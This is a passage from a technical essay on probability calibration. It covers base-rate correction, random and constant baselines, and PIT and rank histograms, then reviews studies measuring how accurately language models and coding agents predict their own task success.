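This follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a task will succeed equal the overall odds of success multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the task's features are among successes than among failures. The correction replaces the overall odds and keeps the same likelihood ratio.

If the base rate falls from 50 percent to 4 percent, the overall odds fall from 1 to 1/24, so adjusting a prediction for the new base rate divides its odds by 24. A prediction of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/24, or a probability of 0.04. A prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.27, and even 0.99 becomes only 0.80.

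The formula is right when the two sets differ only in their proportions of successes and failures. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each example task, then builds a balanced set by keeping all 40 successes and a random 40 of the 960 failures. About 86 percent of the attempts kept from the 0.20 group are successes, and the formula converts 0.86 back to 0.20.

Correcting for the base rate goes wrong if the evaluator selects tasks by difficulty. With 20 tasks from each of the three groups, the base rate is 0.32, but no task has become easier. The exact forecast is still right, and the correction would wrongly change a prediction of 0.75 to 0.21. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, and so predicts 0.32 for every task, does need the correction, which lowers the prediction to 0.04. For forecasters with partial information, it is safer to fit a new recalibration curve to attempts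 at the kind of tasks they will face.

The correction doesn't turn percentiles into probabilities, because it assumes predictions that were calibrated on a balanced set, and percentiles were not. If we apply it to uniform predictions for the example tasks, the mean corrected prediction is 0.10, which is still 2.5 times the base rate.

Predictions that stay uniform when nearly everything fails are probably percentiles or guesses. Suppose a forecaster's predictions were uniform and calibrated on a balanced set. On a set with a base rate of 4 percent that met the formula's assumption, their mean would fall from 0.5 to 0.35 even before any correction, because more failures would mean more low predictions.

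### Random predictions as a baseline

Yang and colleagues used uniform random predictions as the baseline in their experiments on capability calibration. They tested three language models (Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) on two datasets of factual questions, three of mathematics problems and two of general exam questions. For each question, they sampled 100 responses and used the share that were correct as the target.

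They compared three main ways to get a confidence from the question alone, before the model answers it:

- **Stated confidence:** The model reasons about how likely it is to answer correctly and gives a probability.
- **Yes/No probability:** The researchers ask the model whether it can answer correctly, and use the probability it gives to "Yes" relative to "No".
- **Probe:** A linear model predicts the success rate from the language model's internal activations, after training on other questions.

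They also recalibrated the first two with isotonic regression on training questions.

For a question with success rate μ, a uniform random prediction has an expected squared error of 1/3 − μ + μ². Averaging over questions gives their formula for the baseline:

1/3 − μ̄ + μ̄² + σ²

Here μ̄ is the mean success rate and σ² is the variance of the success rates. The same quantity can be written as

1/12 + (0.5 − μ̄)² + σ².

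The first term comes from the random scatter of the predictions, the second from their wrong average, and the third from differences between questions. A constant forecast of μ̄ has only the third term, so its error is at least 1/12 lower than the random baseline's on any dataset, and lower still when the mean success rate is far from one half. For the example tasks, the random forecast's error is 0.308 and the constant forecast's is 0.013.

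Yang and colleagues didn't include a constant forecast, but the accuracies they report set an upper limit on its error. Each success rate μ lies between 0 and 1, so μ² is at most μ, and the variance σ² is at most μ̄(1 − μ̄). The last row below gives this limit for SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The other rows give Yang and colleagues' results, with the mean squared error first and the rank correlation between confidence and success rate in parentheses.

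| Method | Olmo-3-7B (1.92% correct) | Qwen3-8B (3.10% correct) | gpt-oss-20b (3.90% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.313 (0) | 0.311 (0) | 0.301 (0) |
| Stated confidence | 0.274 (0.10) | 0.467 (0.02) | 0.189 (0.33) |
| Yes/No probability | 0.042 (0.13) | 0.601 (−0.06) | 0.600 (0.09) |
| Probe | 0.013 (0.16) | 0.031 (0.03) | 0.026 (0.16) |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.014 (0.09) | 0.027 (0.04) | 0.022 (0.33) |
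| Yes/No probability, recalibrated | 0.015 (0.13) | 0.028 (−0.06) | 0.024 (0.11) |
| Constant at the mean | At most 0.019 | At most 0.030 | At most 0.038 |

For Olmo, stated confidence and the Yes/No probability both beat random numbers but lose to a constant. The probe's error of 0.013 is below the limit of 0.019, but the constant's true error may be lower still, so it isn't clear that the probe wins. (A forecaster would have to estimate the mean from other questions, but being wrong by one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the error.)

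Applying the same limit to the other datasets shows that the problem isn't confined to SimpleQA. Without recalibration, the method beats the random baseline in 54 of the 63 combinations of method, model and dataset, but loses to a constant in at least 10 of those 54. The baseline is also too easy to beat when nearly every attempt succeeds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Olmo is right 93 percent of the time. Its Yes/No probability has an error of 0.127, well below the baseline's 0.312 but about twice the constant's maximum of 0.062.

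Random predictions can be poorly calibrated even when their mean is roughly right. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Olmo is right 49 percent of the time, so random predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 have almost the right mean. Their ECE is still 0.25, because Olmo is right no more often on questions with a prediction of 0.9 than on questions with a prediction of 0.1.

On SimpleQA, the stated confidence of gpt-oss-20b ranks questions better than any other method, with a rank correlation of 0.33, but its error is about seven times the probe's. Recalibration hardly changes the ranking but reduces the error from 0.189 to 0.022, the lowest of any method for that model, so most of the error came from the overall level of the predictions.

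The prompt for stated confidence may encourage high answers. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands and gives each a verbal label, from "Almost no chance" for 0 to 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1. The average success rates on SimpleQA are all below 0.04, so they all fall in the lowest band. Testing a scale with more labels near zero would show whether the equal bands raise the answers.

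Yang and colleagues also measured how often a model's sampled answers agree, but a model can give the same wrong answer many times. Even with 20 samples per question, this measure had an error of 0.114 for Olmo on SimpleQA, about six times the constant's maximum error.

Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another show the effect of a changed base rate. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on GSM8K had an error of 0.863 on SimpleQA. That is about as bad as predicting 0.96, the model's success rate on GSM8K, for every SimpleQA question, which would give an error between 0.84 and 0.88. Yang and colleagues describe such results as a failure to generalise across domains. Correcting the odds could fix the overall level of the predictions, but it wouldn't help the probe tell which factual questions the model can answer.

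### A histogram that should be flat

Forecasters use a test in which a histogram of probability integral transform (PIT) values should be flat. The test applies to forecasts that give a probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. The PIT value is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. If a forecast gives a 30 percent chance that the temperature will be at most 12 degrees, and it turns out to be 12 degrees, the PIT value is 0.3.

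If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of their forecast distributions, so the probability integral transform (PIT) values are uniform. This doesn't imply any particular distribution for predicted probabilities of success. When each outcome is a single success or failure, a histogram of those probabilities can look completely different from a histogram of the PIT values.

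For discrete outcomes such as success or failure, Gneiting and Ranjan define a randomised version of the probability integral transform (PIT). If the predicted success probability is s, a failure gets a random PIT value between 0 and 1 − s, and a success gets one between 1 − s and 1. The constant forecast always predicts 0.04, so failures get values from 0 to 0.96 and successes get values from 0.96 to 1. Since 4 percent of attempts succeed, the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The exact forecast also has uniform PIT values. The random forecast's predictions are uniform, but 32 percent of its PIT values fall in the lowest tenth of the range and 2 percent in the highest.

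For single attempts, this test is equivalent to checking ordinary calibration. Tasks with prediction s contribute their failures to the PIT histogram below 1 − s and their successes above it, so the histogram stays flat at 1 − s only if a fraction s of those tasks succeed. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) extends this equivalence to several forecasters judged together, and plots one forecaster's PIT values separately for different ranges of another's forecasts. Such a plot would expose the constant forecast, because three quarters of its PIT values would lie above 0.96 among the 20 tasks to which the exact forecast gives 0.75.

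With several attempts per task, the outcome is the number of successes x, and each prediction implies a binomial distribution with cumulative probabilities P. The randomised PIT value is then

u = P(x − 1) + v · [P(x) − P(x − 1)],

where v is a random number between 0 and 1. The documentation of *pit_histogram_sample*, a function for the statistical language R, prints P(x) instead of P(x − 1) as the starting point, which would allow values above 1. It also describes a method without random numbers, which averages over the possible values instead. Paul and Meyer, in *pit {surveillance}*, provide this kind of histogram for count data in another R function.

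With five attempts at each example task, the constant forecast predicts far too many tasks with exactly one success, and the PIT histogram shows this. Tasks with exactly one success get PIT values between 0.815 and 0.985. In a histogram with 20 bins, the two bins from 0.85 to 0.95 would each hold about 22 tasks instead of 50.

### Flat histograms from biased forecasts

Weather centres use a closely related plot. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and call the set of runs an ensemble. For each forecast, they sort the ensemble's values and record where the observation ranks among them. If the observation behaves like another member of the ensemble, every rank is equally likely, and the histogram of ranks is flat.

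Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that an unreliable ensemble can also produce a flat histogram. Hamill also pointed out that a U-shaped histogram, which forecasters usually take as a sign of too little spread, can come from biases that vary with the conditions.

Gneiting and colleagues work through a version of Hamill's example. As in their example of marginal calibration, the outcome varies around a number μ drawn for each case, here with a variance of 1. A master forecaster knows μ but hands each case at random to one of three students:

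- The first student centres the forecast on μ + 0.5, which is too high.
- The second centres it on μ − 0.5, which is too low.
- The third centres it correctly but uses a variance of 1.69, which is too wide.

The outcome falls below the first student's median 69 percent of the time and below the second's 31 percent of the time. The first student's PIT values therefore cluster near 0 and the second's near 1, while the third student's cluster in the middle. When the three sets are combined, these departures from uniformity nearly cancel. The cumulative distribution of the PIT values is never more than 0.0032 from uniform, although every forecast is wrong.

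Proper scores do detect the problem. In 10,000 simulated cases, the students' forecasts had a worse average logarithmic score than an ideal forecaster's (1.52 compared with 1.41). Splitting the cases by student would also reveal the problem, if the evaluator knew who had made each forecast.

*Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) reports that weather centres still rely heavily on rank histograms and on comparisons of an ensemble's spread with its average error. It shows that forecasts can pass both checks even when they vary too much from case to case.

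Suppose each forecast is a bell curve with mean m and variance 1, and m varies around 0 with variance 1. The outcome is m/2 plus independent noise with variance 0.75. The difference between the outcome and m then has variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, as the forecast implies, so the PIT values are uniform even though the outcome averages only 1 when the forecaster predicts 2.

Dirkson and Buehner warn that adjusting an ensemble to improve these checks can make the forecasts worse. They propose checking instead whether the forecasts and outcomes have the same long-run mean and variance, and whether ensemble members correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the outcomes. In the example above, individual ensemble members would have a variance of 2 and the outcomes a variance of 1, so comparing the variances would expose the error.

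### When an even spread is right

Uniform predictions can be calibrated when half of all attempts succeed, but whether they should be uniform depends on what the forecaster knows. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, two independent signals are normally distributed around 0. The success probability is Φ(first signal + second signal), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Each forecaster sees one signal and makes the best possible prediction from it.

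Suppose the first signal has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 1. Both forecasters are calibrated. The first forecaster's predictions are exactly uniform, so 50 percent of them lie between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 76 percent of the second forecaster's. Only 30 percent of the true success probabilities lie in that range, so someone who saw both signals should make more extreme predictions than either forecaster.

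If uniform predictions are calibrated, their AUROC is also fixed, at about 0.833. The success rate equals the prediction at every point from 0 to 1, so a random success has a higher prediction than a random failure with probability 5/6. If half of all attempts succeed but uniform predictions have an AUROC clearly different from 0.833 in a large sample, the predictions aren't calibrated.

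## How well do AI systems predict their own success?

AI systems usually overestimate their chances of success, and their predictions are often only slightly higher for attempts that succeed than for attempts that fail. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where success is measured by tests. Success rates in these studies are mostly well above the 4 percent of the example tasks, but many of the predictions are still less accurate than a constant forecast at the base rate.

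### Before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. A typical task requires about 107 lines of changes across four files. One agent attempted each task, and separate agents using the same model estimated the chance of success at different stages:

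- Before the attempt, an agent read the task description and the existing code.
- After the attempt, an agent reviewed the finished patch.
- Another agent also reviewed the patch, but its prompt told it to look for bugs first.

None of these agents could run the tests. After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex's mean predicted chance of success was 73 percent, while its actual success rate was 35 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's mean prediction was 77 percent, compared with a success rate of 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61 percent, compared with 27 percent.

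| Model | Estimate | Mean prediction minus success rate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Constant's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Before | +0.35 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GPT | After | +0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| GPT | After, looking for bugs | +0.26 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini | Before | +0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Gemini | After | +0.55 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
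| Gemini | After, looking for bugs | +0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude | Before | +0.37 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Claude | After | +0.34 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Claude | After, looking for bugs | +0.20 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

(The last column follows from the success rates.)

All nine estimates have worse Brier scores than the constant forecast. Six also score worse than random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected Brier score of 0.333. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99 percent, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

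For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks better than ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the reviewers had more information. But the differences in AUROC could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer too optimistic. In one failed attempt, the estimate rose from 45 percent beforehand to 82 percent afterwards.

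Across all methods, 62 percent of the predictions for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11 percent of the predictions for successful ones were below 0.3. A model that gave high predictions for every attempt would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show that failures are especially hard to recognise. In Kaddour and colleagues' histograms, the predictions for successes and failures overlap almost completely.

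A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches a mean predicted success probability of 0.74 and Gemini's patches 0.51, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 0.91 and its own 0.72.

The study's histograms compare the predictions for successful attempts with the predictions for failed ones. Each task was attempted only once, so the study couldn't compare the distribution of predictions with the distribution of success rates across tasks.

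### Lowering every prediction or only some

The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest ECE for all three models. It could do this by lowering predictions more for failed attempts, which adds information, or by lowering all of them equally, which adds none. If the mean prediction is too high by g, subtracting d from every prediction changes the Brier score by

d² − 2dg.

For any d between 0 and 2g that leaves no prediction below 0, the score therefore improves and the ranking stays the same. When successes are rare, g can be large, and so can the improvement. Dividing every prediction in the random forecast for the example tasks by ten, for instance, cuts its ECE from 0.462 to 0.026 and its Brier score from 0.333 to 0.039, even though the predictions are still random.

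Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the bug-finding review lowered estimates more for failures than for successes. For each attempt, they subtracted the bug-finding estimate from the ordinary review's estimate, then averaged the differences separately for the two groups.

| Model | Mean drop on successes | Mean drop on failures | AUROC, ordinary to bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 to 0.55 |
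| Gemini | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

GPT's estimates fell almost equally on successes and failures, so the prompt added no useful information. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failures, and their ranking improved. For example, one bug-finding reviewer found that a patch added a new field to a search but later code would still omit it from the results. It gave the patch a 25 percent chance of success, compared with the ordinary reviewer's 85 percent, and the patch failed. But the differences for Gemini and Claude were not statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09), and the two models had only 22 and 27 successes.

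By the same formula, subtracting each model's average drop from all of its predictions would cut the Brier score by about 0.08 for GPT, 0.14 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude. The actual improvements were 0.09, 0.14 and 0.10, so most of each came from the lower average, even where a model lowered its predictions selectively.

For GPT, simple recalibration produced far better calibrated estimates than the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the ordinary reviewer's estimates and got an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But because the reviewer's estimates only weakly separated successes from failures, most of the recalibrated estimates would be close to the base rate.

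Two ways of combining GPT's estimates from before and after an attempt show that better calibration can come with worse ranking. Taking the lower estimate reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32, with an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher one raised the ECE to 0.44 but gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best of any method for GPT. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would reject the higher estimate, even though it ranks attempts better and recalibration could correct its level.

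### During the work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates after 25, 50 and 75 percent of each attempt. Claude's mean prediction fell from 0.58 to 0.37 and then to 0.17, while its success rate was 0.27. Comparing the averages at some point between the last two checks would have shown no error, but the AUROC was only 0.52 at both checks. Claude's predictions even fell slightly more on successful attempts (by 0.46) than on failed ones (by 0.38). Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though its final mean prediction was still three times its success rate.

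In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which all became more overconfident as they worked. The researchers gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the model to estimate its chance of eventual success. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

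The prompts may explain part of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues told a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in the work so far, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work. The models and benchmarks also differed.

More information didn't reliably improve the ranking in this experiment either. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after the work than at the first step. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early because their predictions increased quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell as their predictions for the other tasks gradually caught up. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

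In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine programming tasks in turn. For each task it accepted, the model earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and repeated the experiment with 512 sequences of offers. Accepting every offer, or a random half of them, would earn nothing on average.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on later offers, mainly because they became less confident and accepted fewer. Their ability to rank the tasks, measured by AUROC, hardly changed. They could already rank the tasks to some extent, but this was of little use while they expected to succeed at nearly everything. GPT-4.1's predictions barely changed after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models made roughly rational choices given their own predictions, so their losses came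 mostly from predicting badly.

Barkan and colleagues report average predictions, success rates and AUROC. They don't compare the distribution of predictions with success rates on individual tasks.

### Comparing predictions with repeated attempts

*Blind Spots* comes closest to having the data for such a comparison, with 32 attempts per task. It tests two small models (Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B) and one large model (GLM-5.2) on the 100 command-line tasks in TBLite and the 89 in the harder TB2.1.

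| Model | TBLite: predicted | TBLite: observed | TB2.1: predicted | TB2.1: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

(The predicted averages come from adding the reported overconfidence to the observed success rates.)

The three models overestimated their success rates by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points on TBLite and by 15, 24 and 41 points on TB2.1, the harder set. All three lowered their predictions on TB2.1, but by only two or three points less than their success rates fell. Qwen's average prediction fell by about 17 points while its success rate fell by 20, so its predictions reflected most of the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

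On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax and 0.40 for Qwen. Predicting each model's overall success rate on every attempt would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. GLM-5.2 nearly matched that score, partly because it succeeds so often that high predictions add little error.

Averages also hide how wrong some individual predictions are. On one TB2.1 task, Qwen and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81 percent, while Qwen failed all 32. The 95 percent upper bound on Qwen's success probability is 9 percent.

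Qwen never solved 39 of the 89 TB2.1 tasks, so many of its success rates are at or near zero. *Blind Spots* plots the distribution of these rates but doesn't compare it with the distribution of predictions. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions can't be smaller than the gap between their means, so it is at least 0.41 for Qwen on TB2.1. *Blind Spots* also doesn't report AUROC for the advance predictions, so it's unclear how well they separate the tasks Qwen never solved from the rest.

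The models did better than chance at judging finished work. Choosing one of Qwen's 32 attempts at each TB2.1 task by Qwen's own scores yielded a success on 36 percent of tasks, and choosing by GLM-5.2's scores did so on 44 percent. Random choice would succeed on 22 percent and perfect choice on 56 percent. But good selection doesn't require calibrated scores. On one task, Qwen judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was.

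### Recalibration without skill

Recalibration can fix the level of the predictions without making them much more useful. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the probabilities a model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) of the program it wrote, rather than asking it for a prediction.

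Some of these models rarely succeeded. CodeLlama solved only 75 of the 1,140 tasks (about 6.5 percent) in BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems that Barkan and colleagues also used. Its average token probability was higher for the programs that failed (0.956) than for those that passed (0.943). None of the programs in the top quarter by average token probability passed, while a random quarter would have included about 19 that did.

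Rathnasuriya and Yang then fitted recalibration curves to four fifths of the programs and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating through the data. For CodeLlama, a logistic curve cut the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061. But predicting the overall success rate for every program would also have scored 0.061, so the skill score was about 0.001. The highest skill score for any model and confidence measure on BigCodeBench was 0.017. On MBPP+, an easier set where the models solved 46 to 71 percent of the tasks, it was 0.041.

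Further training can also change a model's confidence without changing how well that confidence ranks correct programs above failed ones. Training OpenCoder to follow instructions raised its average token probability on failed MBPP+ programs from 0.87 to 0.92, while its AUROC stayed close to 0.5. The same kind of training also raised DeepSeek-Coder's confidence on failures, but it improved the model's AUROC from 0.44 to 0.57.

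These results don't show what success probabilities the models would output if prompted for them. A token's probability measures how likely it is to come next, not how likely the finished program is to work. The models are also small, and the tasks are short Python problems rather than long projects.

Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the distributions of confidence for passing and failing programs. They also made 50 attempts at each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks and plotted how many succeeded. The models solved most tasks either reliably or not at all, and CodeLlama never solved about 90 tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang didn't compare the distribution of successes with the models' confidence.

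### Calibrators fitted to whole runs

A more detailed record of an agent's work might help identify failures. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarise the token probabilities from an agent's entire run in 48 numbers, including measures of how confidence changed between steps and how steady it was within each step. A logistic regression trained on past runs then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that a finished run succeeded.

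On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the agent's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.656 and a Brier score of 0.531. The best version of the calibrator reduced these to 0.031 and 0.090. Its AUROC, which measures how well predictions rank successes above failures, was 0.644, compared with 0.614 for stated confidence, so nearly all the improvement came from correcting the overall level of the predictions. If the agent answered 10 percent of the questions correctly, always predicting 10 percent would also give a Brier score of 0.090. The agent's actual success rate is needed to tell whether the calibrator does better than a constant forecast.

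Zhang and colleagues also took a calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and tested it on Humanity's Last Exam. The ECE rose to 0.504, but the AUROC was 0.645, the same as for the calibrator trained on the exam itself. Since it separated successes from failures equally well, correcting the overall level of its predictions might have removed much of the error. On graduate-level science questions, a calibrator trained on simple factual questions had an AUROC of 0.629, compared with 0.706 for one trained on the science questions, so correcting the overall level wouldn't have been enough.

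One paper describes a general calibrator, trained on seven other datasets, as having the best calibration on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a calibrator trained on GAIA. But its Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUROC (0.647 against 0.686) were worse. A constant forecast at the base rate never has a Brier score above 0.25, so the general calibrator's skill score relative to that forecast was at most 0.02.

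Grading errors are another concern, because the language model that graded the answers agreed with human experts 90 to 95 percent of the time. If only about 10 percent of answers are right, the grader's mistakes could be nearly as common as correct answers. The study reports ECE, Brier scores and AUROC, but not distances between predicted and observed distributions.

### Training models to predict their own success

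*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains the agent itself, rewarding the confidence it states at each step according to whether the whole run succeeds. In ALFWorld, the average confidence fell close to the per-step success rate of 0.057. The expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 across the four training methods, and the Brier score dropped from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Always predicting 0.057 would have given a Brier score of about 0.054, so two of the methods did clearly better than a constant prediction and the other two roughly matched it.

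The reward itself may explain some of the remaining overconfidence. To keep predictions from collapsing to 0 or 1, two of the methods add a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) for a stated confidence c. With an ordinary Brier reward, this bonus makes the best confidence for a success probability p

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4

instead of p. A run with a success probability of 0.01 would get the highest expected reward at a confidence of 0.15. The two methods with this bonus had an ECE of about 0.115. The other two, which instead rewarded confidence that differed from the average for the same task, had an ECE of about 0.053. When successes are rare, a bonus that pulls predictions towards the middle can defeat the purpose of a proper score.

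The study also measures the ability to rank tasks separately from the ability to distinguish successful and failed attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, the AUROC between tasks rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. The AUROC between attempts at the same task showed no reliable improvement, but only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures. It rose by 0.07 in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. An operator needs the first ability to decide which tasks to attempt and the second to decide whether to abandon an attempt.

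Some of an agent's apparent ability to predict its own success comes from how far it is into a run. In tests on recorded ALFWorld runs, training raised the AUROC of success predictions from 0.517 to 0.681, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.787. The study therefore also compares attempts at the same step. It doesn't compare the distribution of predictions with the distribution of success rates.

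A model that learns to predict its accuracy in some subjects may not be able to do so in others. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how strongly the model's answers favored one option. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer would then predict success. This matters most when the success rate is near zero, because a model may fail in the same way every time.

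*Beyond Confidence* (2026) finds that a model's ratings of the effort a task needs and of its own ability to do it predict correct answers better than its stated confidence does, especially on harder tasks. Such ratings may therefore help rank tasks by likelihood of success, but they aren't probabilities, so they would still need recalibration before anyone could compare them with success rates.

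### Do newer models predict better?

Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to predict their success on all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks before any attempt. They turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the whole task before giving its prediction. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked tasks better than chance, as measured by AUROC. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. GPT and Llama models showed neither trend, though several of them had a higher AUROC than most Claude models.

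Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models rated their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The Princeton group summarises this on its website, under *Key Findings*, as "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", though the τ-bench results don't support so broad a claim.

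Higher success rates could account for some of the better calibration. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration as one minus the expected calibration error (ECE). A model that always states a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of 0.50 if it succeeds 40 percent of the time and 0.05 if it succeeds 85 percent of the time, so its calibration improves even though its predictions stay the same. To separate this effect from better prediction, an evaluator could test the newer models on harder tasks, where they fail as often as the older ones did.

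The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print for AUROC, which measures ranking, gives no credit when a success and a failure have the same confidence, whereas the usual definition gives half credit. If their code follows the formula, models that repeat a few round numbers would look worse at ranking than they are. The τ-bench results rest on only 26 tasks, because the researchers excluded 24 that had errors. Excluding them noticeably improved measured calibration, since a wrong answer key makes a model that solved the task look overconfident.

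Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and used the repeated runs to measure how consistently a model succeeds or fails. They checked confidence using ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, but did not compare the distribution of predictions with the distribution of success rates.

The newest models may instead underestimate their abilities. In quick experiments for *LLMs don't know who they are* (December 2026), Variengien asked recent models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 gave an estimate similar to that of Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from a smaller tier. The estimates barely changed when the models could search the web and write code to test their own abilities. Most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must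 be newer models. An estimate of general capability is not a prediction of success on a particular task, so these models could still be overconfident about tasks they almost always fail.
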